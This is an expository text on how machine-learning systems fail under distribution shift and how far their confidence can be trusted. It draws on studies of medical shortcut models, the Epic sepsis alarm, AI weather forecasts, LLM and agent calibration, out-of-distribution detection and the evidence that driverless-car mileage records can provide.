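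A model can score well at an outside hospital without detecting the disease. If more men than women have the disease at both the training hospital and the outside one, a model that recognises a patient's sex from an X-ray and relies on it will do fairly well at both. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise sex at new hospitals, and that differences in patient positioning also carried over to those hospitals. They concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

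A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcuts as a major reason. Better data collection helps avoid them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that differences in image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

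A model's score can fall even when the hospital stays the same. A COVID-19 model in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) had an AUROC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution. The collection periods overlapped, though the second ran 11 months longer.

### A sepsis alarm in use

The best-known outside test of a medical model examined an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used the alarm, which came with their patient-record software from the company Epic. Epic had reported AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.83. But in a study published in 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the alarm on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis, and measured an AUROC of 0.63.

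At the alarm threshold used in the study, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one who did. The alarm is meant to catch patients with sepsis whom doctors have failed to treat in time, but the ones it caught made up only 7% of all patients with sepsis.

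Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data, so the 2021 figures do not describe the current product. But in 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found a problem in the original model that can affect any such alarm. Much of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis came from records of what doctors were already doing, such as ordering tests. Its AUROC was 0.62 on scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but close to chance when the researchers left out scores from after clinicians had begun to suspect it. Information from doctors' actions can raise a model's test score even though it comes too late to help anyone.

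### Predictions that change the outcome

A sepsis alarm changes the data that people later use to evaluate it. If it prompts doctors to treat a patient who then recovers, the records show an alarm but no crisis, so it looks like a false alarm. A useful model can therefore appear to get worse after hospitals adopt it.

Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues showed in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) that a model can hurt patients and still look accurate. In a hypothetical example, 200 cancer patients all receive radiotherapy. Of the 100 with slow-growing tumours, 70 survive for six months, and of the 100 with fast-growing tumours, 50 do. A model learns these rates correctly. Doctors then decide to spare patients radiotherapy, which is hard on them, if their predicted chance of survival is below 60%, so new patients with fast-growing tumours no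 longer receive it. But fast-growing tumours respond well to radiation, and without it only 20 of every 100 of these patients survive for six months.

Thirty more people have died, but the model's AUROC has risen from 0.60 to 0.75 because patients with low predicted survival now die more often. A hospital that monitored only this score would conclude that the model had improved. A calibration check would reveal a change, since the model predicts 50% survival for a group in which 20% survive. But the usual response to poor calibration is to retrain on recent data. The new model would correctly predict 20% and give doctors a stronger reason to withhold treatment.

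Van Amsterdam and colleagues also note that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, its use has not changed what happens to patients. Good calibration in the field may therefore mean the model is useless for decisions, though most people would find it reassuring. The radiotherapy example went wrong because a forecast of survival under existing care was treated as a forecast of survival without that care. Making the forecast more accurate would not fix this. A randomised trial can show the effect of changing care based on the model, by comparing how patients fare with and without it.

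### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasting avoids most of these difficulties. A forecast does not change the weather, forecasters learn the outcome within days, and the laws of physics stay the same. Machine learning models now beat conventional physics-based forecasts on many standard scores, but they may still fail on events more extreme than any in their training data.

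In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues tested whether a model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained several versions of FourCastNet, a learned global weather model, on records from 1979 to 2015. One version was trained on all the records, and another on records without cyclones in categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual five-step scale. They then used each version to forecast category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

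All the versions were about equally accurate for global weather, so a standard test would not have distinguished them. But the version trained without strong cyclones could not forecast the category 5 storms accurately. Training on many weaker storms had not enabled it to predict how a stronger one would develop, so it could forecast a moderate storm for a coastal city when a devastating one was coming.

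Other versions were trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These versions had some skill in forecasting category 5 storms in that region because their training data included similar storms from elsewhere. This supports a version of the coverage view in which a model can apply what it learned in one region to another, as long as its training data include storms of that strength somewhere.

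FourCastNet is an early model, but a broader comparison found the same weakness in stronger ones. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with the European weather centre's main physics-based model. The physics-based model had smaller errors for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly every forecast length. The learned models predicted too few records, and they underestimated record heat by more the further the temperature exceeded the old record. Average scores barely reflect these errors because records are rare. A forecasting centre can protect itself by running both kinds of model.

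### Agents that succeed and then fail

An AI agent may fail at a task it completed earlier, even if neither the task nor the model has changed. In the ICML 2026 version of their study, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail at random.

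They calculated twelve metrics, covering consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. One of them measures whether an agent gets the same result each time. If it succeeds at a task with frequency p, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Consider two agents that both have 80% accuracy. One always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so its consistency is 1. The other succeeds four times in five on every task, and its consistency is 0.36. A user can learn what to give the first agent. With the second, any task might fail, and the chance that it completes the same task five times running is 33%.

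Accuracy rose quickly over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when only the wording of a request changed. Recent models broke rules much less often than earlier ones, and their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

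These results fit the view that a higher score does not bring dependability, but the evidence has limits. Two of the three robustness metrics were already near their maximum for most models, which left the overall score less room to rise. The team used only one software framework for each benchmark, and a different one might have produced steadier agents. Developers have since released more capable models, which may be more consistent. The tests can also be unreliable. Other researchers had found mistakes, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, and agents scored much better on the other 26.

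Pan and colleagues propose an even stricter standard. They count a correct answer as a failure if the agent reached it through invalid reasoning, because the same reasoning may give a wrong answer next time. They count it as a success when an agent notices a gap in its reasoning and hands the case to a person.

### When users change

Agents can also receive new kinds of requests. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this using WildChat, a collection of a million real requests to OpenAI's chatbots from April 2023 to May 2024. They divided the requests by date, type of user and place, then trained three small language models (7 to 14 billion parameters) on different parts, producing 81 trained models.

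For each of 192 shifts, the study compared a model trained on the old kind of request with one trained on the new kind. Both models answered 100 new requests, and GPT-4o judged which answer to each request was better.

| What changed | Model trained on old requests lost | Won |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 88% | 1% |

The rest were ties. The average of 73% is the share of comparisons lost, although Seegmiller and Preum describe it as a performance drop. A model could lose nearly every comparison by a small margin and still give acceptable answers. A simple explanation for the small effect of time is that the model trained on newer requests was also trained on the older ones, so the two models were more alike than in the other comparisons.

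The researchers also measured how far the requests had changed, using a score where 1 means the two sets are alike. The score was 0.96 for random samples, 0.61 for different types of user, 0.54 for different times and 0.05 for different places. By this measure, a change of user type was slightly milder than a change of time, but models lost about twice as often when the user type changed. An operator who monitored only the size of the shift would have misjudged which change did more harm.

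These were small models trained for a narrow set of users, so the figures do not apply directly to a large general chatbot. The figures are more relevant to a firm that adapts a small model to its current customers and then expands abroad.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A test at the new site would settle most of these questions, but someone has to supply the correct answers, which may take an expert's time or years of waiting. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate accuracy from unlabelled inputs alone. The simplest method uses the model's average confidence as the estimate, so an average confidence of 82% at a new hospital gives an estimated accuracy of 82%.

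Networks are often overconfident, so engineers first adjust their confidence on labelled data from the original site until the average confidence matches the accuracy there. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, argue that a single adjustment is not enough when some answers are rare. If 95% of patients are healthy, a network tends to be too confident when it answers "healthy" and not confident enough when it answers "diseased". Their tool, MOVAL, fits a separate adjustment for each possible answer and combines several measures of confidence.

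Adjusted probabilities can also give estimates of other scores, such as sensitivity. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, with an average disease probability of 80%, and clears the other 900, with an average of 2%. It should have found about 80 cases and missed about 18, so its estimated sensitivity is 80/98, or 82%. Sensitivity matters because a model that cleared everyone could still have high accuracy if the disease were rare.

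Across six tasks and 6,572 test settings, MOVAL reduced the error of such estimates by 43% in real-world image classification and by more than half in *segmentation*, where a model outlines an object such as a tumour. Most settings changed how the images were made, for example by using a different scanner. Those changes often make an image harder to read, so the model's confidence falls along with its accuracy.

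This link fails when a model relies on a shortcut. A model that identifies waterbirds by the water behind them may be just as confident when it mistakes a land bird beside a lake for a waterbird. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of label-free methods, found that they failed on datasets where a misleading feature was strongly correlated with the answer. They worked much better when the researchers split another dataset into groups without such a feature. So the estimates are least reliable when a model relies on a shortcut, which is what misled the developers of the COVID-19 models.

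No algorithm can accurately estimate a model's performance in every setting from unlabelled inputs alone, because those inputs don't show whether the right answers have changed. Suppose two hospitals have statistically identical X-rays but different criteria for the disease, so that a model is right about 95% of patients at the first and 65% at the second. Any method that uses no labels from either hospital must give both the same accuracy estimate, so it will be wrong by at least 15 percentage points at one of them.

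This is concept shift, and it may be common outside image recognition. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation*, analysed 7,650 pairs of populations in real-world tables and found that changes in the relation between inputs and answers were more common than changes in the inputs alone. Tables often leave out something that affects the outcome, whereas a photograph usually contains everything needed to label it. Label-free estimates are therefore better suited to a model that reads scans than to one that predicts illness from a patient's records.

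A new hospital can estimate a model's accuracy directly by labelling a random sample of its own cases with the correct answers. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 cases are enough to estimate that accuracy to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, whatever kind of shift has occurred. The hospital has to label a new sample whenever its patients, equipment or criteria change.

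## Can a model tell when it is likely to be wrong?

Abstention and label-free monitoring both rely on a model's confidence scores, but what makes those scores good enough depends on their use. A doctor who reads "90%" as a nine-in-ten chance of being right needs the scores to be calibrated. A hospital that sends a radiologist the tenth of scans on which the model is least confident needs only a good ranking, in which predictions more likely to be wrong get lower scores.

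A model can be good at ranking its answers by how likely they are to be right and still be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Model A gives 95% confidence to every right answer and 90% to every wrong one. Its ranking is perfect, with an AUROC of 1, but its average confidence of 93% is far above its 60% accuracy. Model B gives 60% to every answer, so it is calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. With some labelled cases, an engineer could learn that 90% from model A means the answer is wrong, and adjust for it. Adjusting model B's confidence scores in this way would not help separate its right answers from its wrong ones, because they all have the same score.

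Researchers often use the *Brier score*, which depends on both abilities. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of being right and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Model A scores 0.33 and model B scores 0.24, so model B ranks higher even though it cannot separate its errors from its successes.

### A confident target recogniser

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was confident that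 it was right 90% of the time.

This is a calibration failure of about 65 percentage points, but the figures are round numbers from a general's spoken summary. The viewing angle and the number of missiles changed together, so either could have caused the errors. Defense One's article does not include the number of images, how the program expressed its confidence, or whether it was less confident when it was wrong. If it was, operators could still have used its confidence to choose which detections to check first. Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on such programs.

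### Confidence as conditions get worse

Two years earlier, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) had measured the same problem more carefully, comparing several ways of estimating uncertainty on images, text and online advertisements. The image tests used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths. The table gives the calibration error for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The 75th percentile is the error that a quarter of the distorted test sets exceeded.

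| Method | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the distortions grew stronger. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary images, but the temperature that suited them was too low for badly distorted ones. On the advertising data, where the researchers replaced some of the inputs with random values, temperature scaling gave slightly worse Brier scores than no correction. Ensembles held up best on most tests. Their advantage did not seem to come from size alone, because doubling the width of a single network brought no such improvement.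 An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of ten.

Even ensembles made many confident errors when the right answer was not among the available choices. In one test, classifiers trained to identify ten classes of bacteria from DNA also received DNA from 60 other classes. The best method was correct on fewer than 65% of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence.

Uncertainty estimates can sometimes still separate wrong predictions from right ones after a shift that lowers accuracy. Maganti trained a model to trace blood vessels in one collection of retinal images and tested it on two others. Its overlap with the vessels that experts had traced fell by 6.5 points. But when Maganti measured uncertainty by rotating and flipping each image, the AUROC for separating wrong pixels from right ones stayed above 0.83, compared with 0.88 on the original collection. One likely reason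 is that the edges of vessels and the thinnest vessels are hard to trace in any collection, so the model remains uncertain about the same kinds of pixel. A new disease or an unfamiliar object may not have such recognisable areas of difficulty.

### Why confidence can grow far from the data

Many networks, like the small braking network described earlier, are built from ReLU units, which output either zero or a straight-line function of their inputs. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that such networks almost always become highly confident on inputs far from any they were trained on.

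If an input keeps moving in one direction, it eventually reaches a region where no more of the network's units switch on or off. From there the network's raw scores change linearly, so the gap between the top two usually keeps growing. As it grows, the softmax gives the top class a probability that approaches 100%.

Take a model that screens for diabetes using blood glucose in millimoles per litre. Suppose that above a reading of 7, the score for "diabetic" exceeds the score for "healthy" by

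gap = 0.5 × (glucose − 7)

A reading of 9 gives a gap of 1 and a confidence of 73%. Suppose a laboratory switches to milligrams per decilitre, which makes every number 18 times larger. A healthy patient's reading of 5 is then recorded as 90, so the gap is 41.5 and the model's confidence that the patient has diabetes is almost 100%.

Pixel values are bounded, so a photograph can move only so far from the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that this limits how high the confidence can go. Hein and colleagues also found that training a network to be unsure about inputs far from the training data greatly reduced the problem, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. A simple range check would catch the glucose error, but few shifts are so easy to describe.

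### Probable images and typical images

A generative model can fail to recognize unfamiliar inputs, even though it seems better suited to the task because it estimates how probable an input is. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reported that models trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those in their training data. The models seemed to have learned simple pixel statistics rather than what the pictures showed.

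High probability alone is also a poor sign that an input is familiar. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with ten tails. But 100 heads in a row comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts. A detector that used probability to measure familiarity would rate this very unusual result as the most familiar.

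*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which a better model of the familiar data makes a worse detector. Familiar measurements follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data treats −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, although unfamiliar values are much likelier to be near 2. Its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar values is 0.86. A much worse model, which places the familiar data far below 0, treats larger values as more suspicious and scores 0.92. The best detector depends on what the unfamiliar data look like, which the familiar data cannot show.

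### When detection cannot be learned

Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked when an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar classes from familiar data alone. They found a necessary condition for such learning and used it to prove that no algorithm can do it in several settings.

Unfamiliar inputs can be hard to detect when they overlap with familiar ones. Suppose a detector uses only the brightness of a scan, and the brightness of familiar scans is spread evenly from 0 to 10. Half of all future scans will show a disease missing from the training data. The brightness of scans with this disease is spread evenly from 5 to 10 at hospital A, and from 0 to 5 at hospital B. Flagging everything above 5 gives an error rate of 25% at hospital A, because it wrongly flags half of the familiar scans. At hospital B, the same rule also misses every scan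 with the new disease, so the error rate is 75%. The two error rates add up to 100% for any rule, so lowering one raises the other. The training data are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them cannot show which rule to use.

If the new disease always produced a brightness above 10, flagging those scans would work perfectly. Fang and colleagues accept that some of the conditions behind their impossibility results may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, also found that several negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning. The weaker definition lets the number of training examples needed depend on the problem, whereas the strict one requires a single number to be enough for every problem of a given kind. But an engineer who does not know what the unfamiliar data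 will look like may then be unable to tell how many examples are enough.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Li and colleagues argue that most detectors in use are more basically flawed because they rely on the classifier's uncertainty. That uncertainty measures how hard it is to choose among the familiar labels, not whether the input belongs to any of them. A classifier may be uncertain about a familiar kind of photograph, such as a desk with a computer and a cup, because two labels fit. When the researchers compared such photographs with images of unfamiliar objects, uncertainty scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

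The opposite error, accepting unfamiliar images, was also common. Across 14 image models, a threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

Detectors that measure distance between features can also miss unfamiliar inputs. In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. A distance score separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance, because training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats.

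They then tested the usual remedies:

- **Larger models and more data** helped. But even when the researchers trained a simple classifier on labelled examples of both kinds, using the features of the largest model, its AUROC stayed more than 5 points short of perfect on the hardest test.
- **Measuring epistemic uncertainty** became less useful as the familiar data grew. More data makes the possible versions of the model agree with one another, including on inputs that none of them has learned about.
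- **Training the model to be unsure about a set of outliers** improved detection on most tests, but lowered accuracy on distorted images of familiar objects by more than 10%.
- **Adding an "other" category** worked only for things similar to its training examples. With cups and skyscrapers as the examples, the model recognised bottles as "other" but often failed with hamsters, which resembled the porcupines in one of its familiar classes.

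The result on epistemic uncertainty need not contradict the success of ensembles in the 2019 comparison. Most of that comparison tested models on distorted pictures of familiar objects, for which one of the available labels was still right, and not on objects that had no correct label.

The critique is strongest for new kinds of object, because the classifier's answer is then certain to be wrong. It matters less when the model can still handle the unfamiliar input. In one of the language tests, more than 95% of the sentence pairs from a second dataset passed as familiar, but that dataset involves the same task as the training data, so many of the model's answers may have been right. Li and colleagues acknowledge that people often want a model to work on images from a new hospital rather than reject them. A hospital should therefore test how well the model's confidence separates right answers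 from wrong ones on its own cases, rather than rely on a high score for detecting unfamiliar images.

### How training changes a language model's confidence

A language model can express confidence through the probabilities it gives to possible answers or by stating a number when asked. Training with rewards can distort the probabilities. Suppose answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. If a model gives A with probability q and earns 1 point for each right answer, its average reward is

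0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is highest when q is 1. The reward pushes the model towards answering A every time, so its probability for A becomes 100% although A is right only 60% of the time. Pretraining on text minimises −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q) instead, which is lowest when q is exactly 0.6.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six openly available models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On multiple-choice questions, that training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points but also raised the average calibration error from 0.06 to 0.19. Using the chat format raised the error further, to 0.22. The training usually combines rewards with imitation of example answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rewards. Earlier work cited in the paper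 suggests that one mechanism may be that the models developers use to score answers during training often give confident answers higher scores, whether or not they are right.

The assistants were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as a user's. The difference averaged 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked. Presenting the answer as the user's therefore improves calibration without retraining.

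Training with rewards does not always make a model's stated confidence unreliable. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including five reasoning models, which developers typically train with rewards for correct answers. In one task, the models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and stated the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. Official life tables give the true chance. The reasoning models had an average calibration error of 0.04, compared with 0.15 for ordinary chat models.

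Across all the tests, the models' average confidence was 88% and their average accuracy was 79%. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, as people are. This happens whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does between easy and hard questions. A model that is always 80% confident is underconfident by 15 points on a test where it gets 95% right, and overconfident by 30 points on one where it gets 50% right. A distribution shift that makes cases harder can therefore make an underconfident model overconfident.

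### Comparing models with a person

The best models can now match a person on some tests of confidence. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some require calculation or spatial reasoning. Others ask for a particular word in a famous book, or for something almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

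| | Brier score | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 |

Two of the 15 models scored slightly better than the volunteer, but by less than the models' own variation between runs. The volunteer was better calibrated than any model, but the models' higher accuracy partly offset this, since accuracy also improves the Brier score. One volunteer with a minute per question is weak evidence for how models compare with people in general. The differences between models are clearer. Five of the 15, including one of the newest, did worse than random guessing with chance-level confidence, so a buyer cannot assume that a recent model's confidence is reliable.

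Agents need to estimate their chances of success before they start a task, to decide whether to ask for help. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict their success on computer tasks, such as configuring a server. GLM-5.2, a leading openly available model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. Two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. One of the small models gave itself an 88% chance of success on a task that it then failed all 32 times.

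Recognising success afterwards was easier, though far from perfect. On the easier set, a small model made 32 attempts at each task, and GLM-5.2 tried to pick a successful one. A random choice would have succeeded on 42.0% of tasks and a perfect judge on 85.0%. GLM-5.2's choices succeeded on 64.6%, closing about half the gap between the two.

### Forecasts for open conjectures

Research mathematics is a demanding test because nobody knows the answers in advance and a computer can check the proofs. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, each with a stated chance of success of at least 50%. The researchers removed 13, mostly because the conjectures had already been solved or were faultily stated, and the model worked on the remaining 87.

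| Stated chance | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model's stated probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 open conjectures. It solved nine, which is a remarkable result but a success rate of only 10.3%, compared with an average forecast of 61.7%. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, where lower is better. Stating 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and stating 10% about 0.09. The model often treated a promising reduction of the problem as nearly a proof. For example, it reduced the conjecture it rated at 90% to a set of inequalities that it could not prove.

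The way the list was made exaggerates the model's average overconfidence. Suppose 1,000 conjectures each have a 10% chance of being solved, and a model gives 5% to 900 of them and, by mistake, 55% to the other 100. Its average forecast is correct, at 10%. But if it lists only the conjectures it rates above 50%, the average forecast on the list is 55% and the success rate is still 10%. The study therefore does not show how overconfident the model would be about conjectures chosen by someone else, but it does show that the model's high forecasts were unreliable, which is what matters to a mathematician who asks it for promising problems.

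The ranking looks better, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. But there were only nine solutions, and five of them came from two groups of closely linked problems. When the researchers allowed for such links, on a slightly larger set of 92 conjectures, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes the 0.5 expected by chance. They also could not show that the model had put equal effort into every conjecture, and extra work on those it rated highly would have made the ranking look better.

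### What happens to a certified policy

Engineers can use labelled cases to certify that, for example, at least 90% of the answers a model gives are correct, instead of trusting the model's stated confidence. The certificate holds only for the conditions in which they collected the cases.

Priye and colleagues tested models that sort requests to a virtual assistant by what the user wants. Some requests are out of scope, so any answer to them is wrong. In one test, they raised the share of out-of-scope requests to 30%, a form of label shift. In another, they left the requests unchanged but turned a fraction of the confident correct answers into errors, as a change in company policy might do.

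| Change | Response | Correct among answered | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | Keep the old threshold | 75.3% | – |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweight, with the true shares known | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweight, with estimated shares | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Changed outcomes, 5% severity | Certify again with new labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
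| Changed outcomes, 10% severity | Certify again with new labels | – | 0% |

Reweighting could correct for the label shift, but the model then answered fewer than half of the requests, and estimates of the class shares were not accurate enough to restore the 90% target. Reweighting by the inputs cannot correct for a change in outcomes, but new labels restored the target after the smaller change. After the larger change, no threshold passed, so the system declined every request, which is safe only if people can take over all the work.

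Someone also has to notice the change. The researchers' monitor labelled 5% of requests and checked for a change at 40 points. When outcomes changed by 2.5%, it detected the change only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 probes. Small changes are hard to detect in small samples. If the error rate rose from 5% to 7.5%, a single test with a 5% false alarm rate would need about 540 labelled cases for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If staff labelled one request in 20, the system would have handled about 10,800 requests by then, with about 270 extra errors. Checking repeatedly takes even more labels, because each check adds a chance of a false alarm.

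### Which uses of confidence are justified

The best-supported use of confidence scores is deciding which cases people should check first, where even a moderately good ranking helps. Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases, its AUROC is 0.83, and the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. If a person checks the 200 cases with the lowest confidence, they can catch about 63 of the errors. The error rate among the other 800 is then a little under 5%, compared with 10% across all 1,000. That is a worthwhile gain for a busy clinic, but the remaining error rate is far above what safety engineers allow for a lorry or an aircraft.

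People need recent labelled cases from the place where a model is used to justify weighing harms by its stated probabilities, as Chow's rule does, or promising that 90% of its answers will be correct. Ensembles can make the probabilities less wrong under moderate shifts, but nobody can tell from the probabilities alone how much conditions have changed.

A sudden fall in average confidence is a good reason to investigate. Steady confidence is not evidence that the model is still reliable, because a model can remain confident when outcomes change or when it is given an object that has no correct label. A system that could kill someone in those cases also needs a safeguard that does not depend on the model's confidence.

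A hospital that uses a model's confidence only to choose cases for review should still have radiologists check a random sample of the confident answers. If radiologists see only the scans the model refers to them, they will find errors only among the doubtful cases, however many there are among the rest.

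## How much operating experience shows that serious failures are rare?

Many people trust a long record on the road more than any test score or confidence estimate. If driverless cars cover hundreds of millions of miles and rarely hurt anyone, they are probably safe, however their networks work. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo has relied on its crash record in earlier disputes.

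An operating record is useful evidence because it samples the conditions a system meets in use, including those that no engineer listed. It also reflects how the whole system performs, including its sensors, fallbacks and staff, and it includes data on injuries rather than image-labelling errors. But serious failures are rare, so measuring their rate takes a very long record, and the cars, their software and their routes change in the meantime.

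### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures can ask how large p could be before such a clean record became unlikely, with a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the limit is 0.03%, much tighter than the margin of 1.4 percentage points that Hoeffding's inequality gives for the same number of trials. The limit rises to about 4.7/n with one failure and 6.3/n with two.

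Turning the rule round gives the length of record that a claim needs.

| Rate to rule out | Failure-free record needed |
|---|---|
| 1 dangerous failure per 100,000 hours (the limit for SIL 1) | 34 years |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (American drivers) | 275 million miles |
| 1 dangerous failure per 100 million hours (the limit for SIL 4) | 34,000 years |
| 1 catastrophic failure per billion hours (the aviation target) | 342,000 years |

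The figure for road deaths comes from *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a well-known study from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The study calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. They would have to drive the 275 million miles without a single death, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news report on the study. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

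Even that would show only that the cars were no worse than human drivers. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% would take far longer. The random error in a count of k deaths is about √k, so a 95% margin of 20% requires 1.96/√k = 0.2, or about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

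In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an engineer on a system safety mailing list asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. This is right, but a fleet of that size is a commercial service, so the public would be riding in the cars and crossing the road in front of them before there was evidence that serious failures are rare.

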